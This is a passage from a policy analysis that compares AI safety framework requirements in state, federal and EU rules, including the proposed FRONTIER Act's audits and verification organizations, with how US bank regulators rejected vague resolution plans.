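California and New York dropped audit requirements from their bills, so neither state requires outside review. The annual audit in Illinois could catch missing content, but a reckless threshold that was clearly stated would still pass, because the act has no standard for rejecting it. Illinois also has no system for licensing auditors, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. Virginia's legislators considered a licensing system this year but chose a study instead.

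Appendix 3.5 of the EU Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, unless the model is similarly safe to an existing one or the developer searched early and could not find anyone qualified. These evaluators examine the model, while the developer and the AI Office assess the framework.

The AI Office is working on a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organizations at a workshop in July 2026 and published a report on the workshop in October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* states that evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Workshop participants asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence, which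 are the hardest requirements to meet if the developer pays for the tests.

Anthropic has also let outside assessors work inside the company since October 2026, and OpenAI has done so since November 2026. Anthropic's assessors are six METR staff members. It can't veto what they write, so they could presumably call its framework inadequate. OpenAI's four assessors each work within an agreed scope, which determines whether they may judge its framework. A critical report from any of these assessors would have no legal effect.

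### What the FRONTIER Act would require a framework to contain

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would go much further. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and give two kinds of outside reviewer a role in checking frameworks. A developer's duties would depend on its revenues and its spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer has revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion, while a "very large" one has revenues above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

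Every large developer would have to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must include "information relating to how" the developer carries out nine activities, which mostly match California's topics. "Carries out" refers to conduct, as New York's "handles" does, but "information relating to" requires so little that a single sentence about thresholds would satisfy it for that topic.

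The list also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It omits California's third topic, applying mitigations based on test results, but its item on release decisions covers reviewing the results of "such mitigation", as if an earlier item had dealt with it. On a literal reading, a developer would have to explain how it reviews its mitigations but not how it chooses them.

The bill is stricter than SB 53 in one respect. It counts any unauthorized access to model weights as a critical safety incident, so a framework would have to cover the response even to a theft that had not yet hurt anyone.

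The list matters less than it would in a state law because the Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, covering every item, and would review them each year. A regulator could use this power to require a numerical pass mark. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says frameworks must conform to these minimum requirements. But the bill's section on frameworks never mentions them, and the bill's penalties are for violations of that section. A developer whose framework met the nine items but not the minimum requirements could argue that it owed no penalty. Adding a sentence to that section that requires frameworks to meet the minimum requirements would fix this.

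### The audit and the adequacy assessment

Every large developer would have to hire a third party once a year to audit whether it had "substantially complied" with its framework. The auditor would also describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

This audit would do little about vagueness, because the auditor checks whether the company follows its framework, not whether the framework meets the law's requirements. The provision most likely to help is the requirement that the audit be consistent with "generally accepted auditing approaches". The bill doesn't specify whether that phrase covers the accountants' rule on measurable criteria, but if it does, auditors would have a reason to refuse vague text.

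The FRONTIER Act would also require very large developers to retain an independent verification organization, a private body that the Under Secretary licenses to judge whether the framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations are adequate. The organization would have access to staff, systems and unredacted documents. The developer could impose narrow security rules, and the organization would have to disclose any material limits on its access.

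The organization would report its findings at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. Each report would have to identify deficiencies and recommend corrections, including to the framework. The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the organization would have another seven days to give its opinion of that response.

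Suppose the organization finds that the imaginary developer's framework relies on the word "significant" and recommends publishing the 20-point pass mark from the internal memo. The developer replies that it does not plan to change the text, and the organization writes that this response is inadequate. The developer has met every deadline and apparently broken no rule, because the bill requires it to respond to recommendations but not to adopt them. The Under Secretary could make some corrections mandatory by regulation. Otherwise, the main pressure would come from publicity, since the developer has to publish the assessment report with redactions.

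The organization might also never object to the wording, because it has access to the memo and so needs a clear public text less than other readers do. It can see that the company uses a sensible pass mark and conclude that the company's risk management is adequate. That conclusion would be useful, but the public would still have only the word "significant".

A developer that redacts its published framework would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, so federal officials, at least, would see more than state officials do now.

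### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

Unlike the state laws, the bill includes a standard for adequate mitigation. Mitigation is adequate if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

The bill's standard compares a model's total benefits with its total expected harm, so the more useful a model is, the less protection it needs to pass. Suppose a model will probably bring benefits worth $20 billion a year and has a 1% yearly chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $100 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, so the model passes easily, even if the developer refused to spend $10 million on a filter that would have halved the risk. A standard of reasonable care, like the one in the vetoed SB 1047, would probably have required the filter.

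A more pessimistic reviewer could reach the opposite result. If the same model had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of contributing to a pandemic that killed ten million people, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year, and few reviewers would accept that in exchange for $20 billion. Nobody has good data for choosing between the two estimates, so the verdict would depend heavily on the reviewer.

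The licensing process could narrow these differences. An applicant must submit a plan setting out its benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the Under Secretary must find every element adequate before granting a license. But two organizations with different methods could both get licenses, and a developer could choose between the two organizations.

### Whether paid reviewers would be lenient

The bill doesn't say who pays the verification organization, but the developer "retains" it, so presumably the developer pays. For the annual audit, the bill prohibits payment that depends on the results and bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other. It leaves equivalent rules for verification organizations to the Under Secretary, who must require these organizations to report their funding and guard against conflicts of interest.

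Even a flat fee gives a reviewer a reason to be lenient, because nothing in the bill stops a developer from replacing a strict reviewer with another licensed one. Probably only a handful of companies would count as very large, so losing one as a client could ruin a small reviewing organization.

There is good evidence that audits can fail badly when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that these firms routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories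 cut their pollution.

The FRONTIER Act has something like the second check but not the random assignment or the central fund. The Under Secretary may order an extra assessment, possibly from a different organization, to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. But leniency would be much harder to prove than in emissions testing, where a repeated reading shows fairly clearly whether the first was reported honestly. Two honest reviewers could easily disagree about whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks.

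The threat of losing a license may do more. The Under Secretary must revoke an organization's license if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable mitigation. The organization can keep its license by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer's failure to act was to blame. A reviewer worried about its license would therefore report every weakness it could find, including vague thresholds. Some of those warnings would be unnecessary, but that seems better than leaving weaknesses unreported.

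This threat also has limits, because the failure may come to light only after a disaster, and an Under Secretary with two or three licensed organizations might hesitate to close one of them. The bill also protects licensed organizations from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This near-total immunity removes a reason to be careful that ordinary auditors have, although without some protection few organizations might accept the work, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them.

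The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress each year on whether the organizations were independent of the AI industry. These rules would probably keep out reviewers with obvious conflicts of interest, such as one that a developer partly owned. They would do less to counter an honest firm's reluctance to lose its biggest client, unless the Under Secretary ordered repeat assessments often enough for reviewers to expect them.

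### How the bill differs from the earlier draft

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the frontier AI provisions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a much broader discussion draft from June. The sponsors revised those provisions over seven weeks of feedback, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. The comparison below uses the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis of the discussion draft.

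| Matter | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who judges adequacy | A licensed organization, for every large developer | A licensed organization, for very large developers only |
| Who checks compliance | The same organization, against the draft's own requirements | A third party, against the developer's framework |
| How often | Every six months | Audit yearly; adequacy report at least every six months |
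| State laws displaced | Those that specifically regulate AI model development | Those that impose new duties on transparency, outside review or incident reporting |
| How long | Three years | No end date |

The draft was better at catching vagueness in one respect, because its reviewers would have checked compliance with the law itself, including its requirements for frameworks. Under the FRONTIER Act, the auditor of a large but not very large developer would take the developer's framework as given, and no outside reviewer would have to judge whether the text was good enough.

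Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, had concerns about the draft but, in a statement on Capitol Releases, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" and narrower effect on state law. The bill would displace a narrower range of state laws than the draft, but permanently rather than for three years.

### What would happen to the state laws

The sponsors want one national standard to replace what the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte calls a "patchwork" of state rules. The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside review or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. A state could argue that obligations already in force when the bill passes are not "new". A developer could cite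 the summary in response, but the bill's text is what counts.

If the sponsors' reading is right, the federal wording "information relating to", plus whatever the Under Secretary added, would replace New York's "in detail". Illinois would lose an auditor who could object to missing content. Frameworks could become more or less specific than under state law, depending almost entirely on the federal regulations.

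A more immediate problem is that there might be no American law requiring a framework for up to a year after enactment. The ban on state enforcement has no delayed start date, but developers would have a year to publish a federal framework. Very large developers would have even longer to hire a verification organization, because that deadline is a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client.

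States would keep some power. The bill preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, so California could probably still use its Unfair Competition Law, as it has against OpenAI. State attorneys general who opt in could also enforce the federal duties. They could seek a court order requiring the developer to rewrite a deficient framework, and up to $1 million for each day of a violation. A framework that fell short for 30 days could cost up to $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation of SB 53.

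None of these proposals is law. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23 and was still there in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee session that month to amend the bill. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the AI bills committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor. As of early December, neither chamber appears to have passed the bill, and the June draft remains a discussion draft. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

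## How bank regulators rejected inadequate resolution plans

The verification organizations in the FRONTIER Act could call a framework inadequate but could not make the developer rewrite it. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave US bank regulators the power to require rewrites of a similar kind of document. It requires the largest banks to write plans for their own orderly failure, and two federal agencies can reject a plan and restrict a bank that does not fix it. In April 2016 the agencies rejected the plans of five large US banks and published letters explaining why.

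### The content rule and the legal test

Lehman Brothers had not prepared for bankruptcy when it collapsed in 2008, and the disorder that followed made the financial crisis worse. Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act therefore requires large bank holding companies to file resolution plans, also known as living wills, with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A plan must explain how the company could go through bankruptcy quickly without seriously harming the financial system.

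The Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)* summarizes what a plan must contain: a strategic analysis, the range of specific actions the bank proposes to take, and a description of the bank's structure, its most important subsidiaries, the connections between them and its information systems. This list is not much stricter than SB 53's ten topics. It calls mostly for facts and procedures, and a bank could cover every item in fairly vague language.

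The law lets the agencies jointly determine that a plan is "not credible" or would not lead to an orderly bankruptcy. A plan can address every required topic and still be rejected, because the agencies judge whether it would work.

A joint determination starts a process with four steps:

1. The agencies notify the bank in writing of its plan's deficiencies. A deficiency is a weakness that could undermine the plan's feasibility.
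2. The bank submits a revised plan, normally within 90 days. In 2016 the agencies allowed five and a half months.
3. If the revision is late or inadequate, the agencies may impose stricter capital, leverage or liquidity requirements, or restrict the bank's growth, activities or operations.
4. If the bank still hasn't fixed the deficiencies two years later, the agencies may order it to sell assets or operations. They must first consult the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of financial regulators. Under the current rule on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, they must also find that the sale is necessary for an orderly resolution.

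The agencies call a less serious weakness a shortcoming, and the bank must address it in its next plan. If one agency finds a deficiency and the other finds only a shortcoming, the weakness counts as a shortcoming.

Dodd-Frank has no equivalent of SB 53's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks. A bankruptcy court does not have to follow a bank's resolution plan, and the law sets no fine for a bank that departs from its plan in a crisis. A bank therefore risks sanctions for writing too little but has little reason to avoid being specific. A developer in California has almost the opposite incentives, because it can be fined for departing from what it wrote.

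### From private feedback to public rejection

The banks filed their first plans in July 2012. The agencies found significant gaps, and in April 2013 they issued guidance on five obstacles the banks had to address, such as shortages of cash and poor cooperation between countries. The banks filed their second plans that October.

In August 2014, the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies provide feedback on second round resolution plans of "First-Wave" filers* (2014) criticized the plans of all eleven companies in the first group of filers. The plans relied on "unrealistic or inadequately supported" assumptions, for example about how customers, investors and regulators would behave. The companies had also not made, or even identified, the changes to their structure that an orderly failure would require. These complaints are mainly about inadequacy rather than vagueness, since a plan can clearly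 state an assumption, such as that customers will stay calm, that regulators find unrealistic.

The FDIC's board determined that none of the eleven plans was credible. The Federal Reserve did not make the same finding, so the formal process did not begin. Both agencies warned that they expected to use their powers if the 2015 plans did not respond to the criticism.

The law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2014) observed that this feedback gave most of the largest companies their first chance to discuss their own plans with regulators. Some smaller companies that started filing later had already received specific questions and follow-up meetings.

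In 2016, the Federal Reserve and FDIC finally agreed to reject some of the 2015 resolution plans of eight US banks (*Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans*, 2016).

| Bank | Did the FDIC reject the plan? | Did the Federal Reserve reject it? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street, Wells Fargo | Yes | Yes | Deficiencies to fix by October 1, 2016 |
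| Goldman Sachs | Yes | No | Shortcomings to fix by July 2017 |
| Morgan Stanley | No | Yes | Shortcoming to fix by July 2017 |
| Citigroup | No | No | Shortcomings to fix by July 2017 |

The test evidently leaves room for disagreement. The FDIC was stricter on Goldman Sachs and the Federal Reserve was stricter on Morgan Stanley, although the agencies had read the same plans and coordinated their reviews.

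Four of the five banks fixed their deficiencies, according to the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016). Wells Fargo fixed only one of its three, leaving deficiencies in its legal structure and its shared services, which are internal functions, such as technology, that several parts of a bank depend on. The agencies barred it from establishing international bank entities or acquiring any non-bank subsidiary. If its next revision also failed, the agencies would cap its non-bank and broker-dealer assets at their September 2016 level.

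Wells Fargo submitted a better plan in March 2017, and the agencies lifted the restrictions on April 24 (Federal Reserve and FDIC, *Agencies announce Wells Fargo has remediated resolution plan deficiencies*, 2017). The restrictions, which had lasted just over four months, gave the bank a continuing reason to fix its plan because only an adequate revision would end them. After a developer pays a fine under SB 53, its only such reason is to avoid a second fine.

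### What was wrong with JPMorgan's plan

The agencies' letters are unusually informative about how a regulator can object to a document a firm has written. In their letter to JPMorgan, the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2016) identified four deficiencies in its resolution plan and stated what the bank had to do about each.

Under JPMorgan's strategy, the parent company would pass money to its main subsidiaries just before filing for bankruptcy so that they could keep operating or wind down in an orderly way. If the board acted too late, the money might already be gone.

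The plan included playbooks telling the board's directors what to do in a crisis, but the many actions listed were "not linked to any specific trigger". The agencies also doubted that directors would learn about the company's condition in time. The imaginary AI developer's procedural clause has much the same fault as the playbooks, because it describes a committee and its possible responses but not the test result that would make the committee act.

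The agencies required triggers for passing information to management and the board, and for filing for bankruptcy in time. JPMorgan had to base the triggers on at least capital, liquidity and market measures, and link each one to a specific action. An invented pair of clauses illustrates the change. The first might read:

> If conditions deteriorate, management will inform the board, which will consider supporting the subsidiaries and preparing for bankruptcy.

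A version that met the agencies' demand would look more like this:

> If the group's liquid assets fall below 130% of the amount we forecast it would need in bankruptcy, the treasurer informs the board the same day. If they fall below 110%, the parent company transfers its reserve to the subsidiaries and the board meets within 12 hours to decide whether to file.

The agencies let JPMorgan set the levels of its triggers but required the triggers to be exact and derived from the bank's own forecasts. The agencies therefore didn't need to know the right levels.

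JPMorgan Chase reports in its *Resolution Plan Public Filing* (2016) that it created triggers covering every stage from good health to the point where it could no longer survive, and wrote expanded playbooks for its six most important subsidiaries. It also set up a new holding company to hold money for the subsidiaries and signed a binding contract to support them, which made an important part of the plan enforceable.

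The other three deficiencies also led to changes in both the plan and the company.

| Matter | What the 2015 plan said | What the agencies found missing | What JPMorgan says it supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash before bankruptcy | The parent could move large sums around the group as needed | A measure of each important subsidiary's own position over at least 30 days | New models, larger reserves and cash placed in each important subsidiary |
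| Cash after bankruptcy | Daily cash flows for only the first three days after filing | Each important subsidiary's peak daily needs until it was stable | Daily forecasts for the whole period |
| Legal structure | Principles that left much discretion to permit complexity | Clear criteria that lead to action | New criteria with measures, such as comparing the number of legal entities with the minimum needed |
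| Selling businesses | A few options, with some obstacles left until "the time of the transaction" | A full analysis of obstacles, potential buyers and project plans | 16 options, each with a valuation, likely buyers and files ready for them to inspect |
| Derivatives | Financial support would allow the bank to shrink its trading in an orderly way | A plan in case the support failed or other firms stopped trading with it | A model for unwinding 95% of its investment bank's derivatives in 18 months |

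The agencies complained that the discussions of who might buy a bank's businesses were "generic and could be applied to any business line". This objection is similar to the test of whether a competitor could copy an entry from an AI framework into its own.

The last column is JPMorgan's own account. That December, the agencies confirmed that the bank had adequately fixed the four deficiencies, but they did not vouch for every statement in its public filing.

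### Vague plans and unprepared banks

Not all the 2016 findings are examples of regulators rejecting vague text. The Federal Reserve's online summary of the 2016 letters lists the five banks' deficiencies under 16 headings. They fall roughly into four groups, though the grouping is a matter of judgment and some findings could go in two.

| Main fault | Headings | What the agencies found |
| --- | --- | --- |
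| Vague text | 5 | Undeveloped triggers at Bank of America and JPMorgan; weak criteria for legal structure at JPMorgan, State Street and Wells Fargo |
| Lack of preparation | 7 | Inadequate liquidity models at Bank of America, JPMorgan and State Street; too little progress on shared services at Bank of New York Mellon, State Street and Wells Fargo; criteria that Bank of New York Mellon had not fully applied |
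| Doubtful assumptions or missing analysis | 3 | Bank of New York Mellon's plan for a temporary "bridge" bank; State Street's capital estimates; JPMorgan's derivatives strategy |
| Errors | 1 | Material mistakes in Wells Fargo's plan |

Only about a third of the findings, five in all, were mainly about vagueness. A law that required detail but set no standard of quality would have supported those five, and perhaps the three about assumptions and analysis. It would have done little about the largest group. For example, better wording would not have fixed Bank of New York Mellon's failure to apply its written criteria for simplifying its structure across all its important subsidiaries.

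The two faults often occur together, because a bank that hasn't worked out when it would file for bankruptcy can only write vaguely about it. State Street and Wells Fargo had to identify every critical shared service and map how it supported the rest of the bank. The agencies warned that "stating all critical services are provided in the bank chain does not suffice". Each bank had to do the mapping before it could write an acceptable answer.

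The legal test also made vagueness easier to object to, because the agencies didn't have to decide in the abstract how much detail was enough. They objected to the lack of triggers in JPMorgan's plan because, without them, nobody could be confident that the board would act in time. A developer could respond to New York's "in detail" requirement with twenty pages on its safety committee, but those pages would not help much if the test were whether the committee would stop a dangerous release.

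### The split over Citigroup and the clean results of 2026

The agencies have not jointly found a deficiency in a large US bank's plan since the 2015 round. In 2019 they found that six of the eight largest banks had shortcomings in their ability to produce reliable data under stress (regreport.info's *Fed, FDIC announce 2019 ‘living will’ results* (2019)).

Regulators came close to another rejection in June 2024. The Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (2024) identified weaknesses in the 2023 plans of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan. The FDIC considered Citigroup's weakness a deficiency and its plan not credible. The Federal Reserve considered the weakness only a shortcoming, so Citigroup had until July 2025 to fix it and faced no threat of immediate restrictions. Citigroup had also not yet resolved a data-related shortcoming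 in its 2021 plan.

The line between a deficiency and a shortcoming can be hard to follow. In *Citigroup's Resolution Planning Shortcomings*, the blog bankregblog noted that the agencies had said Citigroup's data problems "could undermine the feasibility of" its plan. The rule uses those words to define a deficiency, yet the agencies called the problems a shortcoming and gave no detailed explanation.

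In May 2026 the Fed and FDIC reported no deficiencies or shortcomings in the eight largest banks' 2025 plans, according to regreport.info's *Fed, FDIC say no shortcomings found in biggest banks' 2025 resolution plans* (2026). The four banks with weaknesses from 2023, which concerned derivatives, had all fixed them. Banking Dive reported that Citigroup had improved its forecasting systems, models and data.

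The regime has also become less demanding. Congress raised the size thresholds in 2018, and a 2019 rule replaced annual plans with plans every two or three years, some covering only selected topics. In January 2026 Comptroller of the Currency Jonathan Gould, who supervises national banks and sits on the FDIC's board, called for further cuts. He suggested a plan every five to ten years would be reasonable and objected to the whole category of "shortcomings", which the statute doesn't mention (*Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould*, 2026).

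Gould also said the FDIC had begun to scale back the separate plans it requires from insured banks. His own agency had proposed ending its requirement for recovery plans, in which a bank explains how it would survive a crisis. The current regulations on eCFR still include the joint test for holding companies' plans.

### Whether banks became easier to resolve

The plans almost certainly became more specific. JPMorgan's new triggers, daily forecasts and sale options are good evidence, as is the agencies' decision to clear them. Regulators also found fewer problems in later plans. GAO's *Financial Company Bankruptcies* (2025), a review by Congress's audit agency, counts 20 deficiencies in plans filed from 2013 to 2023, 18 of them in the five rejected plans from 2015. The plans from 2013 to 2015 accounted for 86% of all deficiencies and shortcomings.

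Officials told GAO that the plans had "matured". The agencies first concentrated on fundamental issues, and later also examined each strategy's substance and whether the bank had the capabilities to carry it out. But GAO counted the regulators' findings and did not test whether the banks could fail safely. The number of findings could also have fallen because banks filed less often or because reviewers became more lenient. Staff and board members rely largely on professional judgment to decide how serious a weakness is.

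Investors' behavior provides some indirect evidence. In *Resolving "Too Big to Fail"* (2018), Nicola Cetorelli and James Traina compared banks that had to write living wills with a statistically constructed comparison group. They estimated that the requirement raised the banks' annual cost of capital by 22 basis points (0.22 percentage points), and interpreted this as a reduction in the subsidy banks receive when investors expect a bailout. If they are right, investors thought the government had become more willing to let these banks fail, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the plans would work.

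None of the eight largest US banks has failed since the requirement began, so their plans remain untested. Gould points out that when two other banks, Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse, collapsed in 2023, neither followed its plan. Switzerland's finance minister said that following the Credit Suisse plan would have been legally possible but would have caused considerable economic damage.

The failures of Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic illustrate the risk of reviewing resolution plans too late more than they test whether a reviewed plan would work. Both banks had filed their plans only a few months before they failed, and the FDIC had not finished reviewing them, according to an FDIC rule reproduced on frtracker.app. The plans also fell under the FDIC's separate rule for insured banks, and the FDIC had never found them adequate.

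Gould also worries that the planning effort may have harmed the FDIC's performance. He cites law professor Michael Ohlrogge's estimate that the cost of resolving failed banks has risen by at least $45 billion over fifteen years. Many of those banks were far too small to need a resolution plan, so the figure is poor evidence against the plans themselves.

Other critics thought the agencies should have gone further. AFR (2016), a coalition that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, welcomed the 2016 rejections but had "major doubts" that the largest banks could ever become safe to fail unless they shrank and simplified. On that view, an excellent plan can distract from a company that is too dangerous to exist in its present form. People who believe no framework could make the most capable AI systems safe enough to build would object similarly.

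### Slow reviews, secret plans and shifting expectations

The agencies took about ten months to respond to the October 2013 plans, nine months for the July 2015 plans, almost a year for the July 2023 plans and more than ten months for the 2025 plans. This was slow even for banks, whose structures change gradually. If a regulator took that long to review an AI developer's framework, the developer could release several models in the meantime.

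The first joint rejection also came nearly four years after the first plans. If California had a similar process that moved at the same speed, the first developer would receive a deficiency notice in late 2029.

Secrecy was another problem. Each plan has a confidential section and a public one, and for years the agencies did not publish the framework they used to assess the plans. *Federal Reserve and FDIC Explain Recent Resolution Planning Determinations* notes that GAO urged them to publish it in a report released on April 12, 2016. The agencies published the framework the next day. In the title of *Resolution Plans* (2016), GAO wrote that regulators "Could Improve Transparency and Timeliness".

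Even the published letters are incomplete. In JPMorgan's, the agencies redacted the sums the parent planned to move to its subsidiaries and the names of some of the entities involved, so readers can follow the reasoning but can't check the figures. The public still learns much more from these letters than it does about the EU AI Office's dialogues with developers, and other banks could use them to improve their own plans.

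Gould's strongest complaint is that the agencies kept changing what they wanted. He says they issued several rounds of guidance in four years and then failed more than half of the largest banks for missing expectations "never before publicly articulated". Cleary Gottlieb also thought the standards kept rising, and its memo on the 2016 letters described them as moving towards an "almost step-by-step" level of detail.

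The JPMorgan letter supports this complaint only in part. The agencies told the bank in February 2015 to identify triggers for the board's actions, and the plan it filed five months later left them out. They also warned the bank in 2014 that they could reject its plan if it didn't make progress. But much of that feedback was private, so outsiders could not have known what the agencies expected. Gould is more persuasive about the liquidity models, whose names and methods first appeared in the agencies' guidance and feedback letters.

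He also argues that banks had to treat this guidance as binding, although the agencies issued it in 2016 without seeking public comment. They first sought comments in 2018, on largely the same guidance. New York's AI office could avoid this problem by defining "in detail" through a formal rule from the start, though that would take longer than writing a letter.

### Which parts of the bank regime AI laws have

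The bank regulators relied on a combination of powers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act grant almost none of these powers, while the EU has most of them in some form.

| Feature of the bank regime | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code and AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal test of the plan's quality | None | None, only "in detail" | Partial: a framework must be "state-of-the-art" |
| Repeated official guidance | No agency with power to define the required detail | Possible through rules, but none proposed so far | Yes, mostly through private dialogue |
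| Full confidential text for the regulator | Not routinely | Not routinely | Yes |
| Examiners inside the company | No | No | No, but the Commission can gain access for an evaluation |
| Sanctions that increase if the firm doesn't improve | One maximum penalty | A higher maximum for later violations | Yes, from informal dialogue to fines and restrictions on models |
| Measurable quantities | None required | None required | Tiers must be measurable, but each developer chooses the measure |

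The quality test probably matters most. Without it, the agencies could have asked JPMorgan for more detail about its triggers, but they would have had no basis for objecting to State Street's capital assumptions, which were clear but unconvincing. The EU's "state-of-the-art" requirement is the closest equivalent, but it compares a developer with the best current practice, which may be poor. The bank agencies could reject the plans of five of the eight largest banks together because their test did not depend on what other banks had written.

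Guidance may be the easiest part for an AI regulator to copy. After each round of resolution plans, the agencies told the banks what had been wrong and what they expected next time. If an AI regulator published similar feedback, smaller developers could learn from the mistakes of larger ones.

Full access to a plan's text is more useful when the regulator also knows the company. Federal Reserve examiners work with the largest banks throughout the year, and the agencies considered "other supervisory information" when they reviewed the plans. In JPMorgan's case, the agencies noticed that the distribution of cash among its subsidiaries appeared to have changed after the bank filed its plan, which they could not have learned from the plan alone. The METR staff now working inside Anthropic might notice a similar gap between a framework and the company's practice, but they cannot issue a deficiency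 finding.

The sanctions were effective partly because regulators already controlled much of what a bank does. They could stop Wells Fargo from expanding until it improved its plan. The closest equivalent for an AI developer would be a restriction on releasing or training new models. The European Commission can restrict a model, but it is unclear whether it could do so just to make a developer rewrite a vague tier. Neither California nor New York can do it under its framework law.

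The comparison between bank resolution plans and AI safety frameworks is weakest on measurement. Every bank measures liquidity in money, and regulators already had common definitions of liquid assets and adequate capital. When State Street's capital estimate looked doubtful, the agencies could require it to meet an existing standard. There is no such standard for how much help from an AI model with a biological weapon is too much, and different developers' trials measuring that help may not be comparable.

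But the difference is smaller than it looks. Gould, who once validated the banks' liquidity models for a living, describes them as "highly assumptions-driven" and less rigorous than other financial models. Some of the agencies' most useful demands also required no common unit. A similar letter to the imaginary AI developer, with invented wording, might read:

> Your framework lists steps that the safety committee may take if a model gives "significant" help with biological weapons. It does not link these steps to any test result, so we cannot be confident that the committee would act before release. Within 90 days, you must identify the result that triggers each step, explain why you chose it, and show that you can strengthen your output filters in the time available.

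An official could write this letter without knowing whether the right trigger is 15 points or 25. But if the developer answered with a 60-point trigger, the official would need the expertise and legal authority to reject it.

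## Rules that could make required content more exact

Lawmakers could ask every developer in advance for the kind of detail demanded in the letter to the imaginary developer. Proposals for doing this differ mainly in who would choose the numbers.

### A test that an outsider can apply

The simplest proposal would require each commitment to be specific enough for a third party to tell whether the developer has kept it, as the vetoed SB 1047 would have done. California could do this by adding one sentence to SB 53, without changing the ten topics it requires.

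The rule should cover consequences as well as steps, because a promise that a safety committee will meet before each release is easy to check but worth very little. An outsider who knows a test result should be able to tell what the developer has promised to do about it. A regulator could check this cheaply by giving two outside reviewers the clause and a made-up result, such as a 26-point gap, and asking each whether the developer may release the model. The clause is too vague if the reviewers disagree.

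The testable version of the biological weapons clause nearly meets this standard already. It mainly needs a promise to keep the evidence:

> If the gap is 20 points or more, we will not release the model until its output filters block at least 95% of the outside laboratory's test requests. We will keep the participants' scores, the marking sheets and the filter logs for five years, and show them to any auditor registered with the state.

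California will soon have such auditors. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes two recently signed laws. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, and SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations.

The test gives developers a stronger incentive to promise little, so it works only alongside a list of important subjects that the framework must cover. The test also does not address the reckless 60-point trigger.

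### Templates with required fields

A template turns a list of topics into a form with a separate space for each fact. Under the EU Code's Transparency chapter, signatories must already fill in a standard Model Documentation Form on matters such as licensing, datasets and energy use, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Safety and Security chapter has no such form for frameworks.

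GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) finds that companies' biological evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It recommends naming a response for each capability threshold and using a standard format to report how much help a model gives. Some of its nine recommendations depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

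METR's example framework shows how a named response might work. For its cyberattack tier, it lists security against theft that must be in place before the company develops such a model, and identity checks on users that must be in place before outsiders get access. A form could ask for both stages separately. With invented entries, the biological weapons clause might become:

| Required field | Entry |
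| --- | --- |
| Risk | The model helps an untrained person produce a biological weapon |
| Test | Trial with 60 adults, half using the model and half a search engine |
| Result that triggers action | A gap of 20 points in average score |
| Action required before further development | Two people must approve any access to the model's weights |
| Action required before release | Filters block at least 95% of 1,000 outside test requests |
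| Who can make an exception | Nobody |
| Date the trigger was set | March 2, five weeks before testing |
| Latest result | 9 points |

An empty box on the form is easier to spot than a missing sentence in a 40-page document. A developer could not answer a yes-or-no question with "We may use third parties where appropriate." The date field would also show whether the developer chose its trigger before or after seeing the results.

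A developer filling in a form could still write "a significant increase" unless the form required a test result. A company that measures how much time a model saves an expert would also struggle with a form designed for trial scores, so it would need room to explain its method.

### Thresholds common to all developers

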